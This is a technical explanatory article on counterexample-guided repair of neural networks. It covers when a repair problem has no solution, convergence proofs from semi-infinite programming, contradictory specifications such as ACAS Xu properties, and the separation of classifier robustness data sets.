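# Neural network repair when no weights can satisfy the specification

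## What it means for a repair problem to have no solution

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it currently breaks, without spoiling what it already does well. The requirement is often a safety rule, such as that a controller must never give a certain command in some range of situations. A popular method, counterexample-guided repair, alternates two steps. A program called a verifier searches for inputs on which the network breaks the rule, and a training or solving step then adjusts the network until it handles those inputs correctly. This can succeed only if some setting of the network's adjustable numbers satisfies both the rule and the demand for accuracy. Sometimes none does, and then further searching and training cannot produce a repair. The same demand can be impossible for one network and easy for another, so the problem has to be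 defined carefully.

### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and applies a function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits it. A neuron is one weighted sum with its bias and its ReLU, and it is active when the input to its ReLU is positive. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The architecture is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the wiring between them. From here on, "weights" means all the numbers set during training, including the biases.

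*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives an example of a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and thirteen weights. With one choice of weights, the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which is the larger of the two inputs. With messier weights, of the sort that training produces, it outputs 3.049 for (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These are close to the maximum, though that is hard to see from the weights. Whether an architecture can meet a requirement depends on all the functions its weights can produce.

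*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* by Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) gives the standard vocabulary for requirements. A property pairs a region of inputs X with a set of allowed outputs Y, and a network satisfies the property if every input in X produces an output in Y. A specification is a set of properties. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The region is typically a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each input. A box contains infinitely many points, so no finite amount of testing can show that a property holds.

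To say how badly an output breaks a property, Boetius and colleagues use a satisfaction function, sat(y), which is zero or more when y lies in Y and negative when it does not. Write θ for all the weights together and f(θ, x) for the network's output at x. Verification is then a minimisation:

minimise sat(f(θ, x)) over all x in X.

If the minimum is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, the x that attains it is the counterexample that violates the property most. Strictly, a verifier is both sound and complete. Sound means, for practical purposes, that the counterexamples it reports are real, and complete means that it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A falsifier is a faster search that is sound but incomplete, so it can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is safe. People also use "verifier" loosely for tools that sometimes stop without an answer.

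### The repair problem and the loop

Boetius and colleagues write the repair problem as

minimise J(θ) subject to sat(f(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here J measures performance. It might be the training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The difficulty is in the words "for every x", which stand for infinitely many constraints on the weights. The counterexample-removal problem keeps only a finite list of them, one for each counterexample x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ found so far:

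minimise J(θ) subject to sat(f(θ, x⁽ⁱ⁾)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The loop begins with an empty list of counterexamples. It solves the counterexample-removal problem, passes the resulting weights to the verifier, and stops if the verifier finds no violation. Otherwise it adds the verifier's counterexample to the list and solves again. If there are several properties, each adds its own constraints, and the verifier checks each property separately.

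The removal problem has only some of the repair problem's constraints, so any weights that solve the repair problem also meet every constraint of the removal problem. Therefore, if the removal problem has no solution for some finite list of counterexamples, the repair problem has none either. Solving the removal problem for a finite list does not show that the specification holds in the rest of the region. But when the loop stops because a complete verifier finds no more counterexamples, its weights solve the full repair problem, and Boetius and colleagues prove that they are also optimal for it.

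In this formulation, accuracy appears only in J, which expresses a preference, not a requirement. Weights that ruin the network's accuracy score badly on J but are still allowed.

### Why the safety property alone is usually easy

If every weight in the last layer except the biases is zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and the biases can set that output to any value. A single property therefore always has a solution, whatever the architecture, as long as the last layer is free to change and Y is not empty. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) similarly observes that a classifier that always answers 1 is perfectly robust but useless, where robustness means that small changes to an input don't change its classification.

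It is often just as easy to satisfy several properties at once, as the most common test case, ACAS Xu, shows. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but researchers also use the name for a set of 45 ReLU networks trained to replace the system's lookup table. The networks take up less than 3 MB together, while the table takes up more than 2 GB. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft (the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and both speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

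Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on the verification algorithm of that name, wrote ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. Five of them apply to the network for the case where the previous advisory was weak left and 100 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation:

- φ1: when the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500.
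- φ2: in the same region, clear of conflict does not have the highest score.
- φ3 and φ4: when the intruder is close and directly ahead, clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.
- φ8: in a large region of encounters, either weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score.

A network that always gives weak left a score of 0, clear of conflict 1 and the other three advisories 2 satisfies all five properties. It would turn the aircraft gently left for as long as the system was on. Yet it does better on this specification than the trained network, for which Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to φ8.

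Some specifications can be satisfied, but not by a network with constant outputs. For the network with no previous avoidance advisory and no time left before vertical separation is lost, φ3 again requires that clear of conflict not score lowest when the intruder is close ahead, while φ6 requires that it score lowest when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and off to the side or behind. No constant output meets both requirements, but they are compatible because the two regions do not overlap. Katz and colleagues report that the trained network satisfies both, so it is a solution.

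The way a property is written can make it trivial. *SpecRepair* (2021), which describes a counterexample-guided repair tool, defines the satisfaction function for φ2 as max(y₂, …, y₅) − y₁, where y₁ is the clear-of-conflict score. Boetius and colleagues write it with the maximum over all five scores, including y₁. That function is never negative, so every network satisfies φ2 as written. This is presumably a notation error, since they go on to repair networks that violate φ2.

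An accuracy constraint rules out constant networks by making accuracy a hard requirement. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) states repair as two inequalities that must hold together: the measured violation stays below a threshold τ, and accuracy on clean data falls by no more than a tolerance ε. The violation is measured on particular faulty inputs, so meeting τ is a weaker result than a proof over a whole region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) instead limits the size of the patch. Its repair problem is to decide whether a set W of allowed weights contains a θ that differs from the old weights in at most k entries and sends every input of the region to an allowed output. A small patch is an imperfect proxy for accuracy, since changing a single weight in the last layer can shift an output everywhere.

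Accuracy also depends on the reference a network is compared with. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian and colleagues trained networks to approximate the ACAS Xu score table and reported that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the widely used networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the tables' advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where the tables call for a manoeuvre. Boniol and colleagues say that operational systems rely on the tables.

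Repair experiments tend to use the old network as the reference. Boetius and colleagues did not have the ACAS Xu training data, so they sampled inputs at random and took the original network's scores as correct. A hard constraint based on those scores would make the repaired network keep many manoeuvre advisories that the table would not give. A hard constraint based on the table would require something the existing networks do not achieve, and their architecture may or may not be able to achieve it. One version of the repair problem could therefore easily have a solution when the other does not.

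### An example with one input

The effect of accuracy constraints is easiest to see on a problem small enough to settle by hand. Take networks with one input x and one output f(x), and require:

- Safety: f(x) is at least 1 for every x in [0.45, 0.55].
- Accuracy: f(0) and f(1) both lie in [−0.1, 0.1].

The constant function 1 satisfies the safety property, and the constant function 0 satisfies the accuracy constraints. To satisfy both, f must rise to 1 in the middle and then come back down. The outcome is different for each of the three networks.

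- One hidden ReLU neuron, all weights free: no solution. Such a function never falls as x grows, or never rises, so it cannot go up and come back.
- Two hidden neurons frozen at ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1), output layer free: no solution. Neither neuron bends between 0 and 1, so f is a straight line there and f(0.5) is the average of f(0) and f(1), at most 0.1.
- Two hidden neurons, all weights free: a solution exists, namely f(x) = k ReLU(x) − 2k ReLU(x − 0.5) with k = 20/9.

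The arithmetic for the solution:

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 20/9 × 0.45 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20/9 × 0.5 = 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 20/9 × (0.55 − 0.10) = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20/9 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

Between 0 and 1 the function is a tent with its peak at 0.5, so its lowest values on [0.45, 0.55] are at the two ends, where it equals exactly 1. Truncating k to 2.222 lowers f(0.45) to 0.9999, which violates the specification. A larger k does no harm, because f(0) and f(1) stay at 0 whatever k is.

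If the accuracy constraints are hard, a single counterexample at x = 0.5 is enough to make the counterexample-removal problem unsolvable for both networks that fail. If accuracy is only a preference in J, each of them has a repair, such as the constant function 1.

### Four reasons why a repair can fail

A repair tool may return nothing because the specification is contradictory, meaning that no function can satisfy it. In the example, adding the accuracy constraint that f(0.5) lie in [−0.1, 0.1] would create a contradiction, since the safety property requires f(0.5) to be at least 1. A bigger network would not help, and the only remedy is to change the requirements. For classifiers, the guarantee in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) that a safety correction preserves accuracy holds only if accuracy is consistent with safety, meaning that the safety property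 never rules out the correct class. This condition excludes such contradictions.

ACAS Xu may be closer to a contradiction than its use as a benchmark suggests. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested against φ2 violate it, but they add that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If the lookup table scores clear of conflict worst at any state in the region of φ2, no network can both satisfy φ2 and match the table exactly. Boetius and colleagues, who repaired φ2 on 34 networks, avoid the same contradiction with the original networks by excluding counterexamples when they compare each repaired network with its original.

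A repair problem is architecture-infeasible when some function meets the requirements but no weights of the given architecture produce one. The network with one hidden neuron is an example, since the two-neuron tent shows that a suitable function exists. A less artificial example comes from database indexes, where a model predicts the position of a key in a sorted list. Boetius and colleagues tried to repair 100 linear regression models of this kind, each a straight line with two weights, so that no prediction was off by more than a fixed number of positions. A straight line's largest violation over an interval is at one of the interval's ends, so the infinitely many constraints reduce to two per property. A quadratic programming solver then either finds the best line or establishes that no line meets the constraints. It found a line for 72% of the models with an allowed error of 100 positions,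 and for 97% with 150. The other 28% and 3% have no solution among straight lines, up to a margin of 0.01 that the experiment added against rounding errors, although an exact lookup would satisfy every bound.

The same experiment shows that a failed run is weak evidence that no repair exists. At an error of 100, the tool SpecRepair succeeded on 58% of the models and an older tool, Ouroboros, on 30%, so both failed on many models for which the solver found a line. The tools were capped at two and five rounds, so these rates probably understate what they can do. Still, someone with only the Ouroboros result could not have told the impossible models from the ones it merely failed to repair.

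A problem can also become impossible because of what the repair method holds fixed. It is frozen-layer-infeasible if the architecture has suitable weights but none that leave the frozen layers unchanged, as in the network with hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1). Moving the second neuron's bend from −1 to 0.5 would let the network represent the tent again. In the terms of *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, freezing a layer shrinks the set W of allowed weights, and a verdict of "impossible" applies only to that W. *WARP* (2026) describes a repair method for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, that changes one layer and keeps the others fixed. It avoids the final classification layer because that layer has only one row of weights per class (two for a yes/no task), which leaves too few free weights as the list of inputs to fix grows.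 WARP instead changes the layer before it, whose number of free weights grows with the size of the model.

Finally, the weights may already satisfy the specification without anyone having proved it. For ReLU networks and properties built from linear inequalities, Bollig proves that verification is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer in finite time. When a tool returns no verdict, the cause is therefore a limit of its method or its time budget. This happens even on the small ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. Katz and colleagues ran out of time on φ1 for 4 of the 45 networks and on φ7 for the only network it applies to. They also caution that their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic and so does not strictly guarantee the verdicts it returns.

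The tent function is an example of a correct network that can fail a check. Interval arithmetic, a crude but fast method, tracks the range of each neuron without accounting for how the neurons vary together. For x in [0.45, 0.55], ReLU(x) lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.05. Combining the worst ends gives a lower bound of 20/9 × (0.45 − 2 × 0.05), about 0.78, which is too low to prove that the output is at least 1. The bound is too low because it pairs x = 0.45 in one neuron with x = 0.55 in the other. A method that treats the two sides of 0.5 separately, and uses the exact straight line on each, recovers the true minimum of 1. Raising k from 20/9 to 3 also works. The accuracy constraints still hold, and the crude bound rises to 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, so interval arithmetic can prove the property.

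## What a repair loop does when no solution exists

When no allowed weights satisfy a specification, a repair loop can behave in three ways:

- The removal problem becomes infeasible after finitely many counterexamples. This proves that the repair problem has no solution either.
- The loop runs forever. Each round removes all the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier always finds another.
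- The training step never removes the counterexamples in the first place. This is typical when it trades safety against accuracy in one loss, because it then settles on a compromise that fails verification in every round.

Only an infeasible removal problem settles the question. Under a set of conditions that a repair method can mostly arrange, it always turns up.

### A proof that infeasibility shows up after finitely many counterexamples

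In 1976 Blankenship and Falk described the same loop for semi-infinite programs, which have finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Each round adds the constraint that the current answer violates most. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) credits them with the theorem that the method converges. It states the theorem for problems that have a solution, but the same argument covers those that don't.

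Write W for the set of weights the repair method may choose from, with any accuracy constraints already built in, and g(θ, x) for sat(f(θ, x)), which is negative exactly when x is a counterexample. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The interval [0, 1] is closed, while (0, 1], which leaves out 0, is not, because 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on lie in it and tend to 0. The proof needs five conditions:

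- W is closed and bounded.
- The input region X is closed and bounded.
- g is continuous in θ and x together.
- The removal step is exact. It returns weights in W that meet every constraint so far if there are any, and reports infeasibility if there are none.
- The verifier always returns a most-violating counterexample.

The claim is that if no weights in W satisfy the property, the removal problem becomes infeasible after finitely many counterexamples. Suppose instead that it never does. Then the loop produces infinite sequences of weights θ₁, θ₂, … and counterexamples x₁, x₂, …, where xₙ is the worst input for θₙ.

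1. W and X are bounded, so some subsequence of the pairs (θₙ, xₙ) converges to a limit (θ\*, x\*). They are closed, so θ\* lies in W and x\* in X. Keep only this subsequence and renumber it.
2. Later weights satisfy earlier constraints, so g(θₙ, xₘ) ≥ 0 whenever n > m. Fix m and let n grow. By continuity, g(θ\*, xₘ) ≥ 0. Now let m grow, which gives g(θ\*, x\*) ≥ 0.
3. Since xₙ is the worst input for θₙ, every x in X has g(θₙ, x) ≥ g(θₙ, xₙ). Let n grow, and this becomes g(θ\*, x) ≥ g(θ\*, x\*) ≥ 0.

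So the weights θ\* satisfy the property on the whole region, which contradicts the assumption that no weights in W do. If there are several properties, the verifier returns a worst input for each, and steps 2 and 3 apply to each in turn.

*A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2019) proves along these lines that either some finite problem is infeasible, and then so is the whole problem, or the endless run has a limit point that meets every constraint. The proof doesn't use the performance measure J, so to expose infeasibility, the removal step may return any weights that meet the constraints, however badly they perform.

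Most of the conditions are easy to meet. A box of inputs is closed and bounded, a ReLU network is continuous in its weights and inputs together, and accuracy constraints such as "f(0) lies in [−0.1, 0.1]" keep W closed. The exception is the bound on the weights. López and Still, in a survey of semi-infinite programming, prove convergence under the weaker condition that the weights satisfying the starting list of constraints form a closed and bounded set. Accuracy constraints can't guarantee this for a ReLU network with all weights free. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Larger factors work too, so the set of weights that meet any given accuracy constraints is unbounded.

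Someone therefore has to cap the size of the weights, and a finding that no solution exists then applies only to weights within the cap. For example, the two-neuron tent function from the previous section must rise from at most 0.1 at x = 0 to at least 1 at x = 0.45, then fall back just as steeply after 0.55, so its slope must change by at least 4 in total. If no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, each hidden neuron can change the slope by at most 1, and the problem has no solution. With a cap of 2.2 it has one, because rescaling the tent's neurons brings every weight down to about 2.1 or less.

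### How many counterexamples it takes

The proof doesn't bound the number of rounds, but a short extra argument does. Let δ be the smallest worst-case violation that any weights in W achieve, which is positive when the problem has no solution. Let K be a limit on how fast g can change as x moves, where the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate. In each round, g is at least 0 at every earlier counterexample and at most −δ at the new one, so the new counterexample is at least δ/K away from all the earlier ones. A box with d inputs and sides of length 1 can hold at most (K/δ + 1)ᵈ points that far apart, so the loop can find at most that many counterexamples in it.

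This bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and it becomes huge when the best weights miss the specification only narrowly. It also implies that the verifier is unnecessary in principle, because a sufficiently fine grid of input points makes the removal problem infeasible immediately. For five inputs, though, a grid with 100 values per input has ten billion points, and López and Still say that adding violated constraints one round at a time is often more efficient.

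Adding the worst counterexample each round, as the Blankenship–Falk loop does, can be a slow way to prove that no solution exists. Turan and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which the lowest achievable objective value is 8. If one also requires a value of at most 7, no solution exists, and a single well-chosen constraint proves it. The Blankenship–Falk loop needs between 16 and 20 rounds, since its lower bound is 6.41 in round 15 and 7.12 in round 20. Turan and colleagues propose choosing the constraint that raises the lower bound most. In neural network repair, the lower bound is the best performance still possible given the counterexamples so far, so an accuracy budget is provably unreachable once the bound passes it.

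For simple models the count is much smaller, and the weights need no cap. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop terminates when g is linear in x and the region is a closed polytope (a bounded region with flat sides), because the worst counterexample is then always at a corner. Their theorem covers problems that have a solution, but the same counting applies when none exists. The current weights already handle every corner on the list, so each new counterexample must be a new corner. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so after at most 32 counterexamples the loop has either succeeded or reached an infeasible removal problem. Boetius and colleagues extend the corner argument to single ReLU and sigmoid neurons on boxes. The argument fails for networks with hidden layers, where the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

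### What goes wrong without closed and bounded sets

The model f(x) = ax, with one weight a, cannot satisfy ax ≥ 1 for every x in (0, 1], since ax drops below 1 once x is smaller than 1/a. But any finite list of counterexamples has a smallest member, and setting a to 1 divided by that member fixes the whole list, so the removal problem is feasible in every round. If a starts at 1 and the verifier returns x = 1/(2a) each time, this repair takes a through 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the loop never ends.

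Two conditions fail here. The weight has no upper limit, and the region excludes its endpoint 0. Without that endpoint, there is no worst counterexample, because ax − 1 approaches −1 as x shrinks but never reaches it. Fixing either condition would end the loop in this example. If the region included 0, the constraint at x = 0 would be 0 ≥ 1, which no weight can satisfy. If a were capped at 10, the run above would end at x = 1/16, where a would have to be at least 16.

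An unbounded weight can cause the same failure on its own. For example, no weight a makes f(x) = ax² − x at least 0 for every x in [0, 1], even though this region is closed and bounded. The worst counterexample is x = 1/(2a), where f equals −1/(4a), and fixing it requires doubling a. Each round halves the violation, so a loop that tolerates small violations will eventually stop and report success, however small the tolerance. The result may be acceptable in practice, but it still violates the specification.

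When the region is not closed and bounded, the loop can also stop with a wrong answer. *Semidefinite relaxations for semi-infinite polynomial programming* (2013) gives an example where the search for the worst violation returns (0, 0) because its optimality conditions hold only there. Depending on the current candidate, the loop then either accepts an invalid solution or repeats the same step forever.

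### Arbitrary counterexamples can hide infeasibility

Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers and show that such a verifier can keep the repair loop from terminating, even for a model with a single weight. In their example, f(x) = θ − x must be at least 0 for every x in [0, 1], and the objective J = |θ| favours weights near zero, so the solution is θ = 1.

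A small addition turns this into an infeasible problem. Require also that f(0) lie in [0, 0.6]. Since f(0) = θ, this limits θ to at most 0.6, while safety at x = 1 needs θ ≥ 1. Every condition of the finiteness proof now holds except the one about the verifier. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexamples that Boetius and colleagues use, 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N:

| Round | Counterexample | Weight after removal | Violation at the counterexample | Worst violation in the region |
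| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/20 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 7/10 |

Both violations are calculated using the weight at the start of the round. The weight approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so the limit of 0.6 never takes effect and the removal problem stays feasible in every round. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would end the loop in the first round.

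Harwood and colleagues found this kind of failure in a published convergence lemma that allowed any violated constraint to be used in place of the worst one. In their counterexample, the loop's answers go 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards 0, while the true answer is −1/2. They also show that requiring each reported violation to be at least some fixed fraction of the worst one is enough to fix the lemma. In the θ − x example, a verifier that guarantees 10% of the worst violation exposes the infeasibility after at most nine counterexamples. Each round cuts the distance between θ and 1 by at least 10%, and 0.9⁹ is about 0.39, so θ is above 0.6 after nine rounds.

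Boetius and colleagues compared early-exit verification with a modified verifier that computes the worst counterexample. On their image classifier and the ACAS Xu networks, the early-exit version usually took less time, even though it often needed more rounds. In *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2008) prove convergence for exact worst-case analysis and report that approximate analysis also seems to work very well. But Boetius and colleagues treated accuracy as a preference in J, so their comparison measured how quickly a loop repairs a network. It gives little evidence about how long an early-exit verifier would take to expose a problem with no solution.

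### An endless run does not show that the problem is infeasible

The weights can grow without bound even when a solution exists. Boetius and colleagues prove, using a solvable problem, that the loop need not terminate when the input region is unbounded. In its simplest form, the problem has one weight θ. The property requires ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x, and J = ReLU(−θ), which is zero for any θ ≥ 0. Every θ ≤ −1 satisfies the property, and θ = −1 is the best of these. If the loop starts at θ = 0, the worst counterexamples are all the x with x ≥ θ, and the only way to remove one while keeping J at zero is to raise θ to at least x + 1. If the verifier always returns x = θ, then θ goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, away from the solution. If θ must also stay between −10 and 10, no allowed θ ≥ 0 remains after eleven counterexamples, and the next removal step returns −1.

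A repair loop can still run forever when the weights and inputs are both bounded. Suppose f(x) = x² − θx must be at least 0 on [0, 1], where the weight θ lies in [0, 1], starts at 1 and should change as little as possible. The only solution is θ = 0. The worst counterexample for a positive weight θ is x = θ/2, and removing it lowers the weight to θ/2. The loop therefore produces 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, converging to 0 without reaching it. Turan and colleagues note that, in general, the Blankenship–Falk loop may not produce a point that meets all the constraints in finitely many steps.

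Adding the accuracy constraint θ > 0 leaves the problem without a solution, yet the loop goes through exactly the same weights and counterexamples as before. Nobody could tell from a run, however long, which of the two problems it belongs to. This happens because the strict inequality excludes the limit θ = 0 from W. Requirements such as "the correct class must score strictly higher than the others" cause the same difficulty, and a small margin fixes it. With θ ≥ 0.01 in place of θ > 0, the removal problem becomes infeasible after seven counterexamples, because 1/128 is less than 0.01. The general bound from the spacing argument is much looser here, at about 80,000 counterexamples. A loop that tolerated violations up to 0.0001 would miss the infeasibility, because it would stop after six counterexamples with θ = 1/64, where the worst violation is about 0.00006.

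Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always terminates for ordinary networks with bounded input regions. The proof above settles this for problems with no solution, provided the weights have a cap and both steps are exact. Neither the proof nor the halving example settles it for problems that have a solution, and the example uses x² − θx, which is not a ReLU network. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to control policies and also gives no general guarantee that it terminates.

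*A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (Tsoukalas, 2011) modifies the loop to test a chosen target value of the objective. The modified loop either finds a point that meets the target and all the constraints or proves that none exists, and under mild assumptions it does so in finitely many steps. For repair, the target would be a limit on accuracy loss.

Another way is to make the problem finite. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination for controllers over a finite number of time steps, provided the sets of constraints are finite and the repair routine always finds a repair if one exists. Each added constraint rules out the current controller, so the set of admissible controllers keeps shrinking. Without finiteness, this shrinking would not guarantee termination. In the halving example, the set of admissible weights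 also shrinks every round, from [0, 1] to [0, 1/2] to [0, 1/4], but never becomes empty. On a real computer each weight has only finitely many possible values, so an exact loop must end eventually, but there are so many combinations that this guarantee has no practical value.

### Why penalty training never reports that a problem is impossible

Many repair tools remove counterexamples by gradient training, with safety as a penalty term in the loss. This training step returns weights whether or not any can satisfy the specification. No weights can do so for the frozen two-neuron network from the previous section, because its output is a straight line between 0 and 1 and can't reach 1 at x = 0.5 while f(0) and f(1) stay within 0.1 of zero. Exact removal detects that no solution exists from a single counterexample.

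Suppose the training step instead minimises

f(0)² + f(1)² + L · max(0, 1 − f(0.5))²,

where L sets the weight of safety against accuracy. Write m for f(0.5), which is the average of f(0) and f(1). For a given m, the accuracy terms are smallest when f(0) = f(1) = m, so the best line is flat and the loss is 2m² + L(1 − m)². Its derivative, 4m − 2L(1 − m), is zero at

m = L/(2 + L).

| L | Output everywhere on [0, 1] | Shortfall in safety | Accuracy constraints |
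| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | just met |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | violated |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | violated |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | violated |

No finite L reaches the safe output of 1, and any L above 2/9 also makes the network fail the accuracy requirement.

Inside a repair loop, this step can appear to make progress. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.5 in every round and each round adds another penalty term with L = 1. After N rounds the output is N/(N + 2), so the shortfall falls from 0.67 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33 over the first four rounds, and reaches 0.02 after 98. But the loop is approaching the constant function 1, which is safe but useless. An exact removal step would never leave a counterexample in place, so if the same input comes back, the training step has failed to meet its own constraints.

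That failure doesn't show that the constraints are impossible. If all the weights of the two-neuron network can change, the tent function is available and the problem has a solution. But training may start from hidden neurons that bend to the left of 0, such as ReLU(x + 0.5) and ReLU(x + 1). Small changes to the weights leave the bends outside [0, 1], so f remains a straight line on that interval, and the flat line at L/(2 + L) is a local minimum of the loss. Gradient descent can settle there with the same output and loss, 2L/(2 + L), as in the frozen network. With L = 10, both runs level off at a loss of 1.67, although the tent function would bring the unfrozen network's loss to zero.

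## Proofs that a specification contradicts itself or exceeds a network's capacity

Some repair problems can be proved impossible before any training starts. The proof may rely on the requirements alone, or it may also depend on the size of the network.

### Requirements that contradict each other

If an input lies in the input regions of two properties, the network's output there must lie in both allowed output sets. The specification is therefore contradictory if the regions overlap and the allowed sets have no point in common. Checking this takes little compute when the regions are boxes and linear inequalities describe the allowed sets. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every coordinate, and a linear program either finds a common output or proves that there is none.

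Checking pairs of properties isn't always enough. For example, a network with three scores might have to satisfy y₁ ≥ y₂ + 1, y₂ ≥ y₃ + 1 and y₃ ≥ y₁ + 1 on the same region. Any two of these properties are compatible, but adding all three gives 0 ≥ 3. The test therefore has to cover every group of properties whose regions share a point.

A hard accuracy constraint requires the network to give a data point its given label. It applies to a region containing only that input, so checking each point once against the properties finds every point whose label a property forbids.

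Requirements can conflict even when their regions only touch. Suppose f(x) must be at least 1 on [0.45, 0.55] and at most 0.1 on [0.55, 1]. Both regions contain 0.55, so no function can meet both requirements. If the second region is instead (0.55, 1], which excludes 0.55, a function that jumps at 0.55 can meet both. ReLU networks are continuous, so no ReLU network of any size can.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives the general version for classifiers that must output each data point's label throughout a ball around it. Let s be half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. If the radius is greater than s, the balls around the two closest such points overlap, and the classifier would have to output both labels in the overlap. If the radius is exactly s, balls without their boundaries do not overlap, but a continuous function that is constant on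 such a ball has the same value on its boundary, so it would need two different values where the two boundaries meet.

Two regions can share a border without contradiction when their properties only compare scores and allow ties. For example, "A scores at least as high as B" on one side and "B scores at least as high as A" on the other are compatible, since the scores can be equal on the border. Adding a margin to both properties makes them contradict each other there. A small gap between the regions removes the contradiction but can require a steep slope. To fall from 1 to 0.1 across a gap of width g, a network needs a slope of at least 0.9/g somewhere, which a cap on the weights may not allow.

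### When a classifier can be both accurate and robust

Most research on this kind of conflict concerns classifiers whose answer must not change when an attacker slightly alters the input. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any r-separated data, some classifier gives every point within distance r of an example that example's class.

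If examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest example will still classify every example correctly after it moves by at most r, apart from possible ties at exactly r. The moved example is at most r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other class.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation of four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier can label every training image correctly under attacks of radius r if the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than 2r.

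| Data set | Usual attack radius r | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Distance divided by 2r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two of them are copies of one image with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Because of the two copies, a specification that requires perfect accuracy on the raw SVHN training set is contradictory even without a robustness requirement. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

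This test requires a nearest-neighbour search and gives a definite answer for a given data set and radius. If there are two classes and the accuracy constraint tolerates some errors, a small extension counts how many errors are unavoidable. It links every pair of differently labelled points whose balls overlap. A classifier must fail on at least one point of each linked pair, so k linked pairs with no point in common force at least k failures. If k is the largest possible number of such pairs, then by König's theorem on bipartite graphs some set of k points includes at least one point from every linked pair, and a suitable function handles all the other points. A demand for 99% robust accuracy on 10,000 points is therefore contradictory exactly when there are 101 or more linked pairs with no point in common.

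### The claim of an inherent trade-off

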